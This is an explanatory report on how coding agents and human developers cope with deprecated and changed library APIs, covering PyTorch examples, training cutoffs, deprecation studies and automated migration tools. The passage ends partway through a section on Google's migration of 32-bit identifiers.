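# Measuring how coding agents handle deprecated and changed libraries past their training cutoff

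## What goes wrong when a library changes after a model was trained?

A software library is a body of code that other programs use through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions, classes and parameters that the maintainers offer for outside use. Maintainers change their libraries to fix bugs, close security holes or add features, and some of those changes alter the API. A language model learns to use libraries from code and documentation published before its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. When a library changes after that date, the model's learned knowledge (what it can recall from training alone) still reflects the older version.

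The mismatch matters most for coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands, edit code and test the result over many steps. Developers give them whole projects, each of which depends on specific versions of libraries. One common task is migration, which means changing existing code to work with a new version of a library or with a different library.

### Versions, deprecation and breaking changes

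A project can fix the version of a library it uses with a version pin. In Python, the line `torch==1.8.0` in a file named requirements.txt pins the project to that release of the library PyTorch. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *LibEvoBench* that large codebases often pin hundreds of packages and rarely upgrade them. The correct call is therefore the one that exists in the pinned version, which may be years behind the latest.

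Semantic versioning is a convention for numbering releases as major.minor.patch, in which only a new major number may bring a breaking change, meaning one that makes existing code fail or behave differently. Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, checked 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries and found that 83.4% followed the convention, but 20.1% of the non-major releases contained breaking changes. Those counts include only incompatibilities that Java checks when it links a program to a library, so they exclude cases where a function keeps its name but starts returning different answers.

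Maintainers usually retire an API in two steps. They first deprecate it, which means they advise against using it and often name a replacement, but leave the old code working, sometimes with a warning. They may then remove it in a later release. Until they do, a deprecated call is easy to overlook because it still runs.

### One function, three names

PyTorch, a widely used Python library for machine learning, has a least-squares function that, given matrices A and B, finds the X that brings AX as close as possible to B. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) use this function's history as their example in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. PyTorch's developers deprecated `torch.gels` in version 1.2 (August 2019) in favour of `torch.lstsq`, and removed it in the next minor release, 1.3, according to the change list in PyTorch's *pypi torch 1.3.0*. They deprecated `torch.lstsq` in version 1.9 (June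 2021) in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`, and removed it in 1.13 (October 2022), also a minor release. Semantic versioning would have required a major release for both removals.

| PyTorch version | `torch.gels` | `torch.lstsq` | `torch.linalg.lstsq` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | works | does not exist | does not exist |
| 1.2 (August 2019) | works, deprecated | works | does not exist |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | removed | works | does not exist |
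| 1.9 to 1.12 (from June 2021) | removed | works, deprecated | works |
| 1.13 and later (from October 2022) | removed | removed | works |

We can guess from these dates what a model would tend to write. A model whose training data ends in early 2019 has only `torch.gels` in that data. Data up to the end of 2020 would favour `torch.lstsq`, with some leftover uses of `torch.gels`. A model with data up to the end of 2021 has about six months of `torch.linalg.lstsq` against nearly two and a half years of `torch.lstsq`, so it will probably produce the deprecated call. Later models have all three names in their data, and should lean towards the newest as more code uses it.

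A recent model can also go wrong by calling a function that is too new for the project, such as `torch.linalg.lstsq` in a project pinned to PyTorch 1.8. Cipollone and colleagues call such errors anachronistic, meaning that the call is valid in some version of the library but not in the one in use. Human programmers make the same mistake. In *Torch.lstsq didn't work*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user called `torch.lstsq` and got a missing-attribute error. The user was told that the function was added in 1.2.0 and that they should install the latest stable release.

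The move to `torch.linalg.lstsq` also takes more than a new name. According to the deprecation notice in PyTorch's *torch.lstsq* documentation, the new function takes its arguments in reverse order and returns different things. The old function took B first, and in problems with more equations than unknowns it stored information about the residuals (the errors of the fit) in extra rows below the solution, so that users had to cut those rows off. The old and new calls look like this:

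```python
X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]   # old
X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution        # new
```

If an agent changes only the function's name, the new function receives B where it expects A, and solves for the X that brings BX closest to A. Since A and B have the same number of rows, the call raises no error and the program continues with the wrong matrix. If they also have the same number of columns, even the shape of the answer is right. Code that unpacks the result into two variables would crash, because the new function returns four values: the solution, the residuals, the rank and the singular values. PyTorch's current documentation warns that one of the new function's default values may also change in a future release.

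### Four kinds of change

The least-squares functions are an example of a replaced API. During deprecation the old call still runs, perhaps with a warning, and after removal it raises an error. Many functions can be replaced at once. PyTorch's version 1.2 release notes, *New TorchScript API with Improved Python Language Coverage, Expanded ONNX Export, NN.Transformer*, list ten linear algebra functions that were removed together, each with its substitute. Python looks up a function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, so an obsolete call in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed long after the upgrade.

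When a library changes a function's parameters, old code may fail, or it may run and return something different. Up to PyTorch 1.10, `torch.linspace(1, 10)` returned 100 evenly spaced numbers by default. Since 1.11 the caller must specify how many, so the old line fails. Code that passes `output_size` to `torch.scatter_reduce` has failed since 1.12, which removed that parameter. A new default value raises no error. Version 1.1 made `torch.unique` sort its results by default, so the same line could return the same values in a different order.

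When a library adds a new API, old code keeps working but may be worse than code that uses the new API. For example, PyTorch 1.12 introduced `nn.Dropout1d`, a layer that randomly blanks out whole channels of one-dimensional data during training. A model trained before that release cannot recall the layer, so it will use an older one or write the operation by hand, and no error message will point to the better option.

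A library change is hardest to notice when a function behaves differently but keeps its name. Before PyTorch 1.13, `torch.floor_divide` cut off the fractional part of a quotient, so −3 divided by 2 gave −1. It now rounds down and gives −2, though its arguments and its results for positive numbers are unchanged. `nn.Dropout2d` changed twice. Up to 1.10, it treated a three-dimensional input as a batch of one-dimensional signals. Version 1.11 treated the same input as a single image and zeroed values along a different dimension, which PyTorch later described as "a silent breaking change". Version 1.12 restored the 1.10 behaviour, with a warning that a later release would bring back the 1.11 behaviour.

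Some changes in behaviour cause an error. Since PyTorch 1.2, comparing two tensors (arrays of numbers) has returned true-or-false values instead of zeros and ones. Programmers used to invert the result with `1 - mask`, but that expression now raises an error, and the message gives the operator to use instead.

### Why a training cutoff is not a sharp line

Developers do not promise that a model knows every library release before its cutoff and none after it. The spring 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gave two dates for each Claude model. The training data cutoff marks the end of the data used in training, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reliable date was August 2025 and the training data ran to January 2026. The gap was six months for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two dates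 were the same for Claude Opus 4.7. By November 2026, the *Models overview* listed June 2026 for all four current models, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, and referred readers to a separate page for the two underlying dates.

A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event, or a library release, long after it happens. For a release from the last month before the cutoff, the training data may contain an announcement and a changelog but hardly any programs that use it.

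Independent measurements also find cutoffs that differ from the stated date. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates an effective cutoff for each resource in the training data. It computes the model's perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability, on dated versions of the same document, such as a Wikipedia article. The effective cutoff is the date of the version with the lowest perplexity, and for many models it differed drastically from the reported cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, partly because a developer may count only the main body of training text and leave out material collected later. That paper treats the release date as the firm upper limit, provided nobody later adds newer facts to the model's standing instructions.

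Models also stay in use for a long time. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists May 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff, August 2025 as the end of training data, and November 24, 2025 as the release date, with retirement no sooner than a year after release. A developer using the model in November 2026 would be relying on knowledge that is dependable only up to May 2025, eighteen months earlier.

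### Why old calls persist in training data

When maintainers introduce a replacement API, nearly all existing code uses the old one. New code then accumulates, but finished projects, tutorials and answered questions stay online even if nobody updates them. Projects pinned to an older version also keep adding old calls, which are correct for as long as the pin holds. Newer web crawls contain old pages too, which *Dated Data* identifies as one cause of the early effective cutoffs. Another is incomplete removal of duplicates, which leaves many near-copies of older text in the data.

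The ratio of old to new code depends on the library and on how long ago the change happened. Wang and colleagues searched public Python code for 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement APIs in eight libraries. They found 9,022 functions that used the old API and 19,103 that used the new one, about twice as many. For PyTorch, old calls made up 42% of the total (4,726 against 6,406). For Transformers, a library of language models that changes quickly, old calls outnumbered new ones 100 to 63. The search covered changes from 2019 onwards, many of which had had years to spread, and it left out pairs for which either API had no examples. The count therefore excludes replacements so new that nobody had used them, which are the ones a model has the least information about.

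Training then merges all of this into one set of weights. Code for version 1.2 is mixed with code for version 2.3, often without labels, and Cipollone and colleagues observe that nothing in the training procedure separates the versions. A model can therefore have learned the right call and still produce the wrong one.

### What an agent can consult

The software around a coding agent's model, known as its harness, gives the agent tools. With them, the agent has four sources of information: what the model learned in training, supplied documentation, the installed package, and the errors and test results from running its code.

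A model writes most library calls from what it learned in training, which is its quickest source, but outdated knowledge looks the same to the model as current knowledge. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, so a model unaware of a change won't look it up. If the old call still runs, nothing later in the process prompts a search.

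Supplied documentation is text that the model reads while it works, either in the prompt or through a tool. It can correct outdated knowledge from training, and researchers call a contradiction between the two a knowledge conflict. But the documentation may describe another version, contain mistakes, include changes made by an attacker, or be incomplete. For example, Cipollone and colleagues found that `torch.Size` was missing from PyTorch's official documentation until version 2.4, in July 2024, although it had been part of the public API since the earliest releases. An agent that treated the documentation as a complete list would have rejected a valid call.

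An agent can settle many such questions by inspecting the installed package, where it can print the version number, list the functions, and read their parameters or source code. This shows what will run, but not always what the maintainers want people to use. Deprecated functions are still present, and so are functions that nobody meant to publish, such as `torch.hub.import_module`, which PyTorch's developers described as "mistakenly public" and removed in 1.11. A list of parameters also would not reveal the change in `torch.floor_divide`, whose parameters stayed the same. And if the agent's test machine has a different version of the library from the machine where the program will finally run, the agent will be inspecting the wrong version.

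Error messages, warnings and tests can be incomplete or misleading guides to what changed. Some error messages include the fix, like the one about inverting a mask, but others give only the symptom. "No attribute" can mean that the function is too old or too new for the installed version, and the forum's advice to upgrade would be wrong for a project that has to stay on its pinned release. Warnings are easy to miss; the one about `torch.linspace` appeared only once per process. Tests catch only the cases they cover. A test that divides 4 by 2 with `torch.floor_divide` passes both before and after 1.13, because the change affects only results for negative numbers. An old test that still checks for the former result of −1 can lead an agent to undo a correct migration.

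## How do human developers respond to deprecated APIs?

Open-source projects keep every past version of their code, so researchers can find when a library's maintainers deprecated a function, list the projects that called it (the library's clients), and check whether developers replaced each call. Developers left most of the calls in place, though the size of that majority depends on which projects the researchers count.

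### What project histories show

*How Do Developers React to API Deprecation?* (Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger, 2012), the earliest of the large studies, examined seven years of changes in more than 2,600 projects written in the programming language Smalltalk. The projects came from a website where the Squeak and Pharo communities of Smalltalk developers kept nearly all of their open-source code. Maintainers deprecated 577 methods (functions that belong to a type of object), but deprecating only 80 of them, or 14%, led to changes in another project. Most of the rest probably had no outside callers. The researchers studied these 80 cases in detail, along with deprecated classes and some changes made without a formal notice, for a total of 113.

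In the median case, 20% of the projects that used the old API removed calls to it. Many of the others had little development after the deprecation, and excluding projects with fewer than ten later commits (saved sets of changes) raised the median to 40%. Also excluding projects that kept adding calls to the old API and never removed any, on the assumption that they had settled on an older version, raised it to 66%. That is a high estimate, because the second exclusion drops the projects that most clearly ignored the deprecation. Even 20% may be too high for deprecations in general, because the 113 cases included only deprecations that somebody had reacted to.

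*On the Reaction to Deprecation of 25,357 Clients* (Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli, 2016) partly repeated the study in Java, where type information shows exactly which library a call belongs to. It covered active GitHub projects that used any of five popular libraries (EasyMock, Guava, Guice, Hibernate and Spring). For every library except Spring, most client projects had never changed the version they used. The share that had changed it ranged from 8% for Guice to 41% for Hibernate, compared with 74% for Spring.

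The researchers measured reactions only in projects that had used a deprecated method and changed versions. Among these, 71% of EasyMock's clients and 65% of Guava's reacted, compared with about 32% for Spring and 31% for Hibernate. Only 16% to 22% dealt with every deprecated call. Just 228 projects reacted across the four libraries, so these percentages describe few projects. Guice had no reactions to count because its maintainers usually removed methods without deprecating them first.

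*On the reaction to deprecation of clients* (Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli, 2017) extended that study to the JDK, the standard library that comes with Java. The researchers chose 60 varied projects, of which 58 contained usable code. Nineteen had changed their Java version, and four had called a deprecated API. No project had done both, so this sample provides no evidence of what developers do when an upgrade deprecates an API they use.

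*To react, or not to react* (Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli, 2019) is the largest study. It covers 50 Java libraries and 297,254 client projects, with code from 1997 to 2017. The client total probably counts a project once for each library it uses, since the researchers had found only 135,729 project files. Deprecation affected 9,317 of the clients. The researchers classified 380 deprecated calls by hand, then wrote rules that sorted 165,216 calls automatically.

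| What happened to the deprecated call | By hand (380 calls) | By rule (165,216 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 290 (76%) | 146,076 (88%) |
| Replaced with a different outside library | 28 (7%) | 15,236 (9%) |
| Project went back to an older version | 19 (5%) | 2,134 (1%) |
| Deleted without a replacement | 23 (6%) | 1,015 (0.6%) |
| Replaced with the project's own code | 2 (0.5%) | 702 (0.4%) |
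| Replaced as the maintainers recommended | 12 (3%) | 36 (0.02%) |
| Replaced with a standard Java function | 6 (1.5%) | 17 (0.01%) |

Both columns show that most deprecated calls stayed in place, but they differ on how often developers adopted the recommended replacement. If the true rate were 36 in 165,216, a random sample of 380 calls would most likely contain no such replacements, but the researchers found twelve in their hand-picked sample. Either that sample was unusual (all twelve came from two projects) or the rules missed many cases. The 36 is therefore weak evidence that almost nobody follows maintainers' advice. There is firmer evidence that developers left somewhere between three quarters and nine tenths of calls in place.

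The 2016 and 2019 studies measured different things, which is why that range seems to conflict with the 71% of EasyMock clients that reacted in the 2016 study. That study counted a project as reacting even if it didn't fix all its calls, and it left out projects that never upgraded. The 2019 study counted individual calls and included those projects, and it found that about 80% of EasyMock's deprecated calls went untouched.

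Other researchers found the same reluctance to upgrade. According to Sawant and colleagues, Kula and colleagues (2018) reported that 81.5% of projects did not change the version of a library they used, and Teyton and colleagues (2014) reported that less than 4% of dependencies were upgraded. All these data predate the wide use of bots that propose upgrades.

### Why developers leave old calls alone

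The 2019 study included a survey of 79 Java developers, who had twelve years of experience on average. The most common reason for not reacting, which 53% gave, was that the suggested replacement was too complicated or not good enough. The change was too time-consuming to be worthwhile for 49%, and 42% preferred to move to a different library. About as many respondents said they were influenced by the fact that deprecated code still runs (38%) as said they were not (37%). In written comments, some mentioned managers who would not pay for the work, or an upgrade that would conflict with another library. One had concluded that a feature was safe because the maintainers had deprecated it long ago and never removed it.

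Many developers never face this decision because they don't upgrade. Only 31% of respondents said they always upgraded. Among the rest, 42% usually held back because of the cost, and 41% because the current version did all they needed. Just under 10% said that deprecations in the new version had put them off. A project on an old release may have no deprecation to react to, because the notice appears only in a later release.

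The survey answers also conflict with the project histories. About 69% of respondents said they always switched to the recommended replacement, but switching was among the rarest reactions on GitHub. Sawant and colleagues suspect that people described what they thought they ought to do. The respondents also differed from the GitHub developers, since 72% worked on industrial or proprietary code and all had chosen to answer a survey about deprecation. The reasons they gave may still be the common ones, but their descriptions of their own habits can't replace the GitHub counts.

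### Replacements, warnings and removal dates

Python's documentation marks `asyncio.iscoroutinefunction()` as deprecated, lists its removal in version 3.16, and directs programmers to `inspect.iscoroutinefunction()` instead. Many deprecation notices give less information. Brito and colleagues studied 661 Java systems and found a recommended replacement in 64% of cases, according to a summary by Sawant and colleagues. *API Deprecation*, a thesis on 26 Java systems, also concludes that deprecation messages give users too little information.

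*Exploring how deprecated Python library APIs are (not) handled* (2020) looked at six well-known Python libraries and 1,200 GitHub projects. It concluded that library contributors handled deprecation poorly, which made it harder for users to deal with deprecated calls. According to *APIScanner* (2021), which describes a tool for finding such calls, inconsistent ways of declaring deprecation make them harder to find.

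A named replacement seems to help developers who have already decided to migrate. Robbes and colleagues compared the advice for 94 Smalltalk methods with what developers did. Of the 56 methods with a specific recommendation, 44 were most often replaced with the recommended method. But a named replacement does not seem to be enough to make developers start migrating. In the 2016 Java study, nearly all the messages that the researchers inspected for EasyMock, Hibernate and Spring named a replacement or stated that none was needed, yet clients seldom replaced a deprecated call with another from the same library. In the 2019 hand-classified sample, every call that developers left alone had a documented replacement.

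Replacing a deprecated API can also take more than swapping one call for another. Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates*, examined 1,000 deprecated Android APIs. Maintainers recommended no replacement for 14% of them, a single replacement for 58%, and two or three for 28%. For example, a programmer who used `getAllNetworkInfo()` has to call `getAllNetworks()` and then `getNetworkInfo()`. The new API took the same parameters and returned the same type of result in only a third of the migrations. These figures make the main complaint in the survey, that replacements are unsuitable or complicated, more plausible.

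Developers can respond to a deprecation warning only if they see it. Java's compiler prints a warning for a deprecated call, and programming editors strike the call through. In the 2019 study, 55% of the cases of inaction involved files that nobody edited again, so their developers had little chance to notice the strikethrough. Python can give even less notice. Its maintainers deprecated a text format code, `'u'`, in the documentation of version 3.3 (2012) but did not add a run-time warning until version 3.13 (2024), so for twelve years programmers who did not reread the documentation had no sign of the change.

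Some evidence suggests that developers respond more when deprecation is signalled more strongly. According to a summary by Sawant and colleagues, Hora and colleagues studied Pharo and found that more projects reacted to changes that maintainers had marked as deprecated than to unmarked ones. Sawant and colleagues also observed more new calls to deprecated methods in Java than Robbes and colleagues had in Smalltalk, and suggest this may be because Java's compile-time warnings are easy to ignore, while some Smalltalk deprecations cause errors when the program runs. The Java and Smalltalk results are only loosely comparable because the languages, communities and methods all differed.

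The evidence that removal dates prompt developers to act is mixed. Guava's deprecation messages often named the release that would drop a method, and 65% of its clients in the 2016 comparison reacted. EasyMock's clients reacted slightly more often, though the study mentions no such dates for that library. In the 2019 study, the maintainers of seven of the 50 libraries regularly removed deprecated features. For four of those seven, developers still did not change more than 80% of the deprecated calls. Removal affects only developers who plan to upgrade, and it may persuade others to keep their current version. Sawant and colleagues cite research on Apache projects in which Bavota and colleagues found that developers preferred not to upgrade to a version that removed features.

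None of these studies varied only the deprecation notice. A trial could do so by giving similar projects the same deprecation with and without a replacement, a visible warning or a date. The evidence so far best supports the view that a replacement affects how developers migrate, while whether they migrate at all depends more on wanting to upgrade or hitting an error that forces them to.

### Neglect or a reasonable choice?

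Leaving a deprecated call in place is often sensible for a stable project with a pinned version, because the pinned version will still include the API. In 26 of the 50 libraries in the 2019 study, deprecated features were rarely or never removed, in some cases because the maintainers had released nothing for five years. The researchers found no security or performance problems among the reasons for deprecating the APIs behind the untouched calls in their hand-classified sample. Migration also carries risk. According to Mahmud and colleagues, McDonnell and colleagues (2013) found in the version histories of ten Android projects that API updates were more prone to problems than other changes.

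Waiting can also save effort. In the thesis on 26 Java systems, maintainers eventually removed more than 40% of deprecated APIs, mostly in major releases. A team that expects to review its code at the next major upgrade can handle all its deprecated calls then. Some developers seem to work this way. When developers in the 2019 study switched to a recommended replacement, they often did so in the same change as the upgrade.

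Other reactions are harder to defend as deliberate choices. In the 2019 data, developers' reactions had little connection with a library's policy, though developers who weighed the risk of removal would react most where removal is likely. Clients of commons-cli and commons-lang3, whose maintainers almost never removed anything, replaced more than half of their deprecated calls with another library, while clients of several libraries that did remove features mostly did nothing.

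Developers also wrote new calls to APIs that were already deprecated. In the 2016 study, this happened in 95% to 100% of the affected projects, including some that later migrated everything. The effort of changing old code does not explain these new calls, since they needed no migration. Developers may have copied a nearby line for consistency or not known about the deprecation.

Delay also leaves developers with work to do later, and the amount varies greatly. Sawant and colleagues counted the statements that clients would have to change to remove every deprecation warning in the latest version. The median was between 3 and 55, depending on the library, and typically involved a single deprecated method. A programmer could change that many in an afternoon. But one Hibernate client had 17,471 such statements, involving 140 methods. In the Smalltalk study, more than half of the projects that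 reacted finished on the day they began, while a quarter took at least 26 days. Leaving old calls in place is therefore usually a defensible risk, at least while the project stays on its version and the deprecation has nothing to do with security, but adding new deprecated calls looks more like habit or ignorance.

The histories can't show how common each is, because a repository records edits but seldom the reasons for them. An untouched call looks the same whether the developer missed the warning, decided to wait, or stopped running that part of the program. Developers gave no explanation for any of the 23 deletions in the hand-classified sample. When the researchers checked 100 apparent switches to another library, 18 of the new calls did something completely different from the calls they replaced. Four of those were deliberate changes of function, and the researchers found no clear reason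 for the other 14. The rules also count a call as ignored if it is in the last recorded version of a file, even if the developer wrote it the week before and meant to fix it. To learn about intent, researchers would have to ask developers about particular calls soon after the deprecation.

### What this means for measuring coding agents

Ordinary human practice is a low baseline. An agent that left 85% of deprecated calls untouched would do about as well as the Java developers in the 2019 study, but that would not be a successful migration. The comparison would also be unfair to the developers, since nobody had asked them to migrate. A fair human baseline would give programmers the same upgrade task, documentation and time limit as the agent, and then test the results. None of the studies of reaction to deprecation did this. Mahmud and colleagues come closest to describing finished work,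 with 4,336 real updates of Android calls, but they collected only completed updates, so their data can't be used to estimate how often developers react or succeed.

Those updates do show how a scoring rule could go wrong. Many Android apps have to run on both old and new phones, so programmers commonly check the system's version and choose the call to match:

```java
if (Build.VERSION.SDK_INT >= specific_version) {
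    replacementAPI();
} else {
    deprecatedAPI();
}
```

This migration is correct, but the deprecated call is still in the code. A benchmark that counted every old name in the finished code as a failure would reject it, yet would pass an agent that deleted the call and lost the feature. Developers acted on 90 deprecated calls in the hand-classified 2019 sample and replaced only 12 of them with the recommended alternative. Some of the other changes, such as switching to a standard Java function, were probably sound, but only tests of the program's behaviour could show which.

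The code that people leave unmigrated also becomes training data, and the Java studies show that active projects keep adding deprecated calls. In the median case in the 2016 study, the method was already deprecated when the developer wrote the call. Training data limited to recent commits would therefore still contain many deprecated calls, some of them in actively maintained files. For a model to learn which library version each call belongs to, the training data would have to keep each project's dependency file together with its code.

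## What can automated migration tools do?

Developers leave most deprecated calls in place, partly because replacing them seems not worth the time, so researchers and companies have tried to automate the work. A migration tool has to detect the outdated call, find its replacement, adapt the call to the replacement's parameters, and check that the program still works correctly. Many tools handle only one or two of these steps.

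### Detecting the outdated call

The simplest detectors look for deprecation markers in a library's source code. *APIScanner*, a code editor extension, lists every Python function or class that has a deprecation label above its definition, raises a standard deprecation warning, or mentions deprecation in its built-in description. It then highlights calls to anything on the list as the programmer types, without running the program. Its accuracy depends on how maintainers mark deprecations. For Matplotlib, a plotting library, it listed 169 deprecated elements against a manual count of 254, because the maintainers announce many deprecations through their own warning function. For the machine learning library scikit-learn, it listed 487 against a manual count of 438, partly because it also picked up warnings that came from other libraries.

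A tool could instead run the program and wait for an error, but it would miss most newly deprecated calls. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, collected 830 pairs of deprecated APIs and replacements (207 classes, 239 functions and 384 methods) from the changelogs of 33 libraries. For each pair, they ran one working call to the old API, unchanged, on successive releases up to August 2025. In 68.6% of the pairs, the call still ran in the release that announced the deprecation. In the other 31.4%, it had failed by then, so users had no grace period.

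Most of the surviving calls ran for a simple reason: in 56.4% of the pairs, the maintainers left the old definition in place after announcing the deprecation. Other calls outlived their definitions. The researchers saw the definition disappear, the call fail, or both in 753 pairs. Both happened in the same release in 563 of these, but in 147 the definition went first. The old call usually kept working in those cases because the maintainers had attached the old name to other code (84 pairs) or because a class inherited a method of the same name (52 pairs). Tornado, a web framework, needs only one line for this:

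```python
get_secure_cookie = get_signed_cookie
```

In the remaining 43 pairs, the call failed while the old definition was still in the source. For example, JAX, a library for numerical computing, withdrew the public name `jax.tree_flatten` in version 0.6.0 but kept the function's definition for internal use. A detector that only searches the source for the old definition would therefore report Tornado's working call as broken and JAX's broken call as working. Looking up the public name in the installed version, as Python itself does, would work better. But a successful lookup does not prove that every use of the function works, and He and Xiao tried only one call per pair.

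### Finding the replacement

If the maintainers name a replacement, a tool can read it from the deprecation notice. Otherwise it has to search, and it could start in the old API's module (source file), which contained the replacement for 79.9% of methods, 55.6% of functions and 39.1% of classes in the 830 pairs. Three quarters of the methods had a replacement in the same class under a different name. Classes are harder to trace because about a third of their replacements had both a new name and a new module. Another quarter had only moved, so a search by name would find them.

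Some tools search by code similarity, comparing the old function's code with every candidate in the new release and ranking the candidates. They assume that the replacement does much the same thing in much the same way. He and Xiao tested three similarity measures, based respectively on the names and symbols in the code, its syntax trees (diagrams of its grammatical structure), and the way data and control pass between its statements. They tracked the correct replacement's rank from release to release. The three measures showed the same trend (rising, falling or steady) in only about 60% of cases. In 306 instances, the replacement's rank shifted by at least a tenth of the candidate list's length in a single release.

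Changes to other candidates caused or contributed to 49% of these jumps. If maintainers add fifty functions to a package, some may resemble the old function more than its replacement does, even though neither the old function nor the replacement has changed. Maintainers also keep extending the replacement after they remove the old function, and each addition makes it less like the code it replaced. A similarity search therefore has more difficulty finding the replacement when a project upgrades late. Among pairs whose rank jumped at least once, jumps occurred in 8.8% of releases after the removal and 2.9% of releases between deprecation and removal, with the old function held at its last version before deprecation.

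Maintainers can also lower the correct replacement's rank. They often replace the old function's body with a single call to the new function, so that both give the same results. In SciPy, a scientific library, this kind of change between versions 1.5.4 and 1.6.0 lowered the correct replacement's rank on all three measures, because a one-line function looks nothing like the long one it calls. But that line names the replacement, so a tool that reads it doesn't need to measure similarity.

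He and Xiao measured how rankings move, but not how often a complete search tool finds the right answer. They needed a known answer for every pair, so they included only deprecations where the maintainers had named a replacement. Their results therefore can't show how well similarity works when no one has named a replacement, which is when developers need it most.

### Rewriting the call

Once a tool has the replacement, it may have little else to change. Of the 731 pairs whose parameters He and Xiao could match, two thirds had identical parameter lists. They excluded another 99 pairs because the match was ambiguous. That ambiguity implies that something had changed, so the share among all 830 is probably closer to 59%. Parameters changed for 41% of functions, 32% of classes and 29% of methods. Among pairs with only one type of change, the most common was an added positional parameter, which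 breaks an old call only if the parameter has no default value. Even when the parameters match, the results can differ, as `torch.floor_divide` shows.

A rewrite rule consists of a pattern to look for and the code to put in its place. Maintainers can write the rules once and publish them with a release, so that each project only has to run them. Google's move from Joda-Time, an older Java library for dates and times, to Java's built-in `java.time` provides a small example. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, list the correspondences that engineers used, including these:

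| Joda-Time | `java.time` |
|---|---|
| `Duration.millis()` | `Duration.ofMillis()` |
| `Duration.getMillis()` | `Duration.toMillis()` |
| `Instant.getMillis()` | `Instant.toEpochMilli()` |

Suppose a program sets a time limit, converts it to a number, and does the same for a starting time:

```java
// before
Duration limit = Duration.millis(500);
long a = limit.getMillis();
long b = start.getMillis();      // start is an Instant

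// after
Duration limit = Duration.ofMillis(500);
long a = limit.toMillis();
long b = start.toEpochMilli();
```

The first line is a plain rename. The other two both call `getMillis()`, so find-and-replace would give them the same new name and break one of them. The tool has to determine that `limit` is a duration and `start` is an instant. Java programs declare these types, so the tool can read them from the code. Python programs often don't, so a Python tool may have to infer the types or run the program to find out. Finally, the tool changes the import lines so that `Duration` and `Instant` refer to the new library.

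Other parts of the same migration need more than simple rules. Joda-Time has an `Interval` type, with a start and an end, that has no equivalent in `java.time`, so Google's engineers chose to represent it with a general-purpose range of instants from another library. If a method returns one of the old types to code that another team maintains, someone also has to decide whether to migrate both pieces of code together or insert a conversion between them.

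Writing migration rules by hand takes work, so some tools derive them from edits people have already made. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions MELT, which uses the language model GPT-4 to turn code examples in pull requests (proposed code changes) into rules for Python libraries. For Android apps, *APIScanner*'s survey of earlier tools describes AppEvolve, which learns from code before and after an update, and CocciEvolve, which needs only one updated example. All of these tools depend on someone having migrated first. They have no edits to learn from when a replacement is new, and may have few even when it is old, because developers seldom adopt recommended replacements.

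### Checking that the program still works

The most widely used upgrade tools update a library's version number but not the code that calls the library. Dependabot, a program built into the code-hosting site GitHub, checks for new releases of a project's libraries and opens a pull request with the new version number. If the new version needs different calls, the developers have to write them.

Even so, Dependabot gets projects to upgrade. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers in 1,823 projects accepted 70% of its 502,752 routine pull requests, half of those within about four hours. Mirhosseini and Parnin had earlier found a rate of 32% for a similar bot, Greenkeeper. Some of the difference is probably due to the 2022 sample, which included only projects that had already accepted at least ten of Dependabot's requests. In 613 JavaScript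 projects, the average gap between the release dates of the versions in use and the latest versions fell from 49 days to 25 in the three months after adopting Dependabot. The gap was already shrinking, but a model that accounts for that trend still associates adoption with a drop of about 31 days.

In the accompanying survey of 131 developers, 85% agreed that they respond quickly to a pull request that they can merge safely. Many consider it safe if the tests pass, and upgrade by hand if they fail. Dependabot can also show a compatibility score, the percentage of automated test runs that passed when other projects made the same upgrade, but He and colleagues found that scores were too rarely available to reassure developers. About 11% of the projects had stopped using Dependabot.

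This practice relies too heavily on passing tests. He and colleagues note that earlier studies found project test suites often unreliable at detecting incompatible updates. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024), a study of Dependabot's compatibility score, cites a 2022 paper by Hejderup and Gousios on this question, *Can We Trust Tests to Automate Dependency Updates?*

A test can pass even after a faulty migration. In Joda-Time, an interval includes its start but not its end. Suppose a shop's discount runs from 9:00 to 17:00, and a tool converts the interval to a range that includes both ends. A test that checks the price at noon passes before and after the migration. But the program now also gives the discount at exactly 17:00, and only a test of that instant would fail. Test coverage would not reveal the gap, because the noon test runs the migrated line.

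Companies therefore also need ways to catch faults after release. Automatic maintenance had taken over much of the routine work at the music service Spotify, but the company's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that "any moderately complex migration still requires many human hands". According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, fixed scripts run into every corner case when applied to millions of lines of code. Spotify's engineers responded by building Honk, an agent that uses Anthropic's model Claude and can test whether its changes build.

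InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reviewed its quality controls as development sped up, and then changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo a release. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026), Singer attributed the strain to the pace of change inside and outside the company, and said that "AI slop" was not among the main problems. If that is right, Spotify would still need monitoring and quick rollbacks even if the model wrote better code.

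### Combining fixed rules with a language model

Google's engineers used a language model for a task that their rules could no longer handle. Many of the company's systems stored identification numbers in 32 bits, which allows a maximum of about 2.1 billion, and the engineers needed to widen them to 64. This involves the same steps as a library upgrade. Ziftci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy shop whose program checks the first bit of each number to see when a toy was made. The code reads bit 31, and after the change it has to read bit 63. It compiles either way, so the compiler gives no warning if someone forgets to update it.

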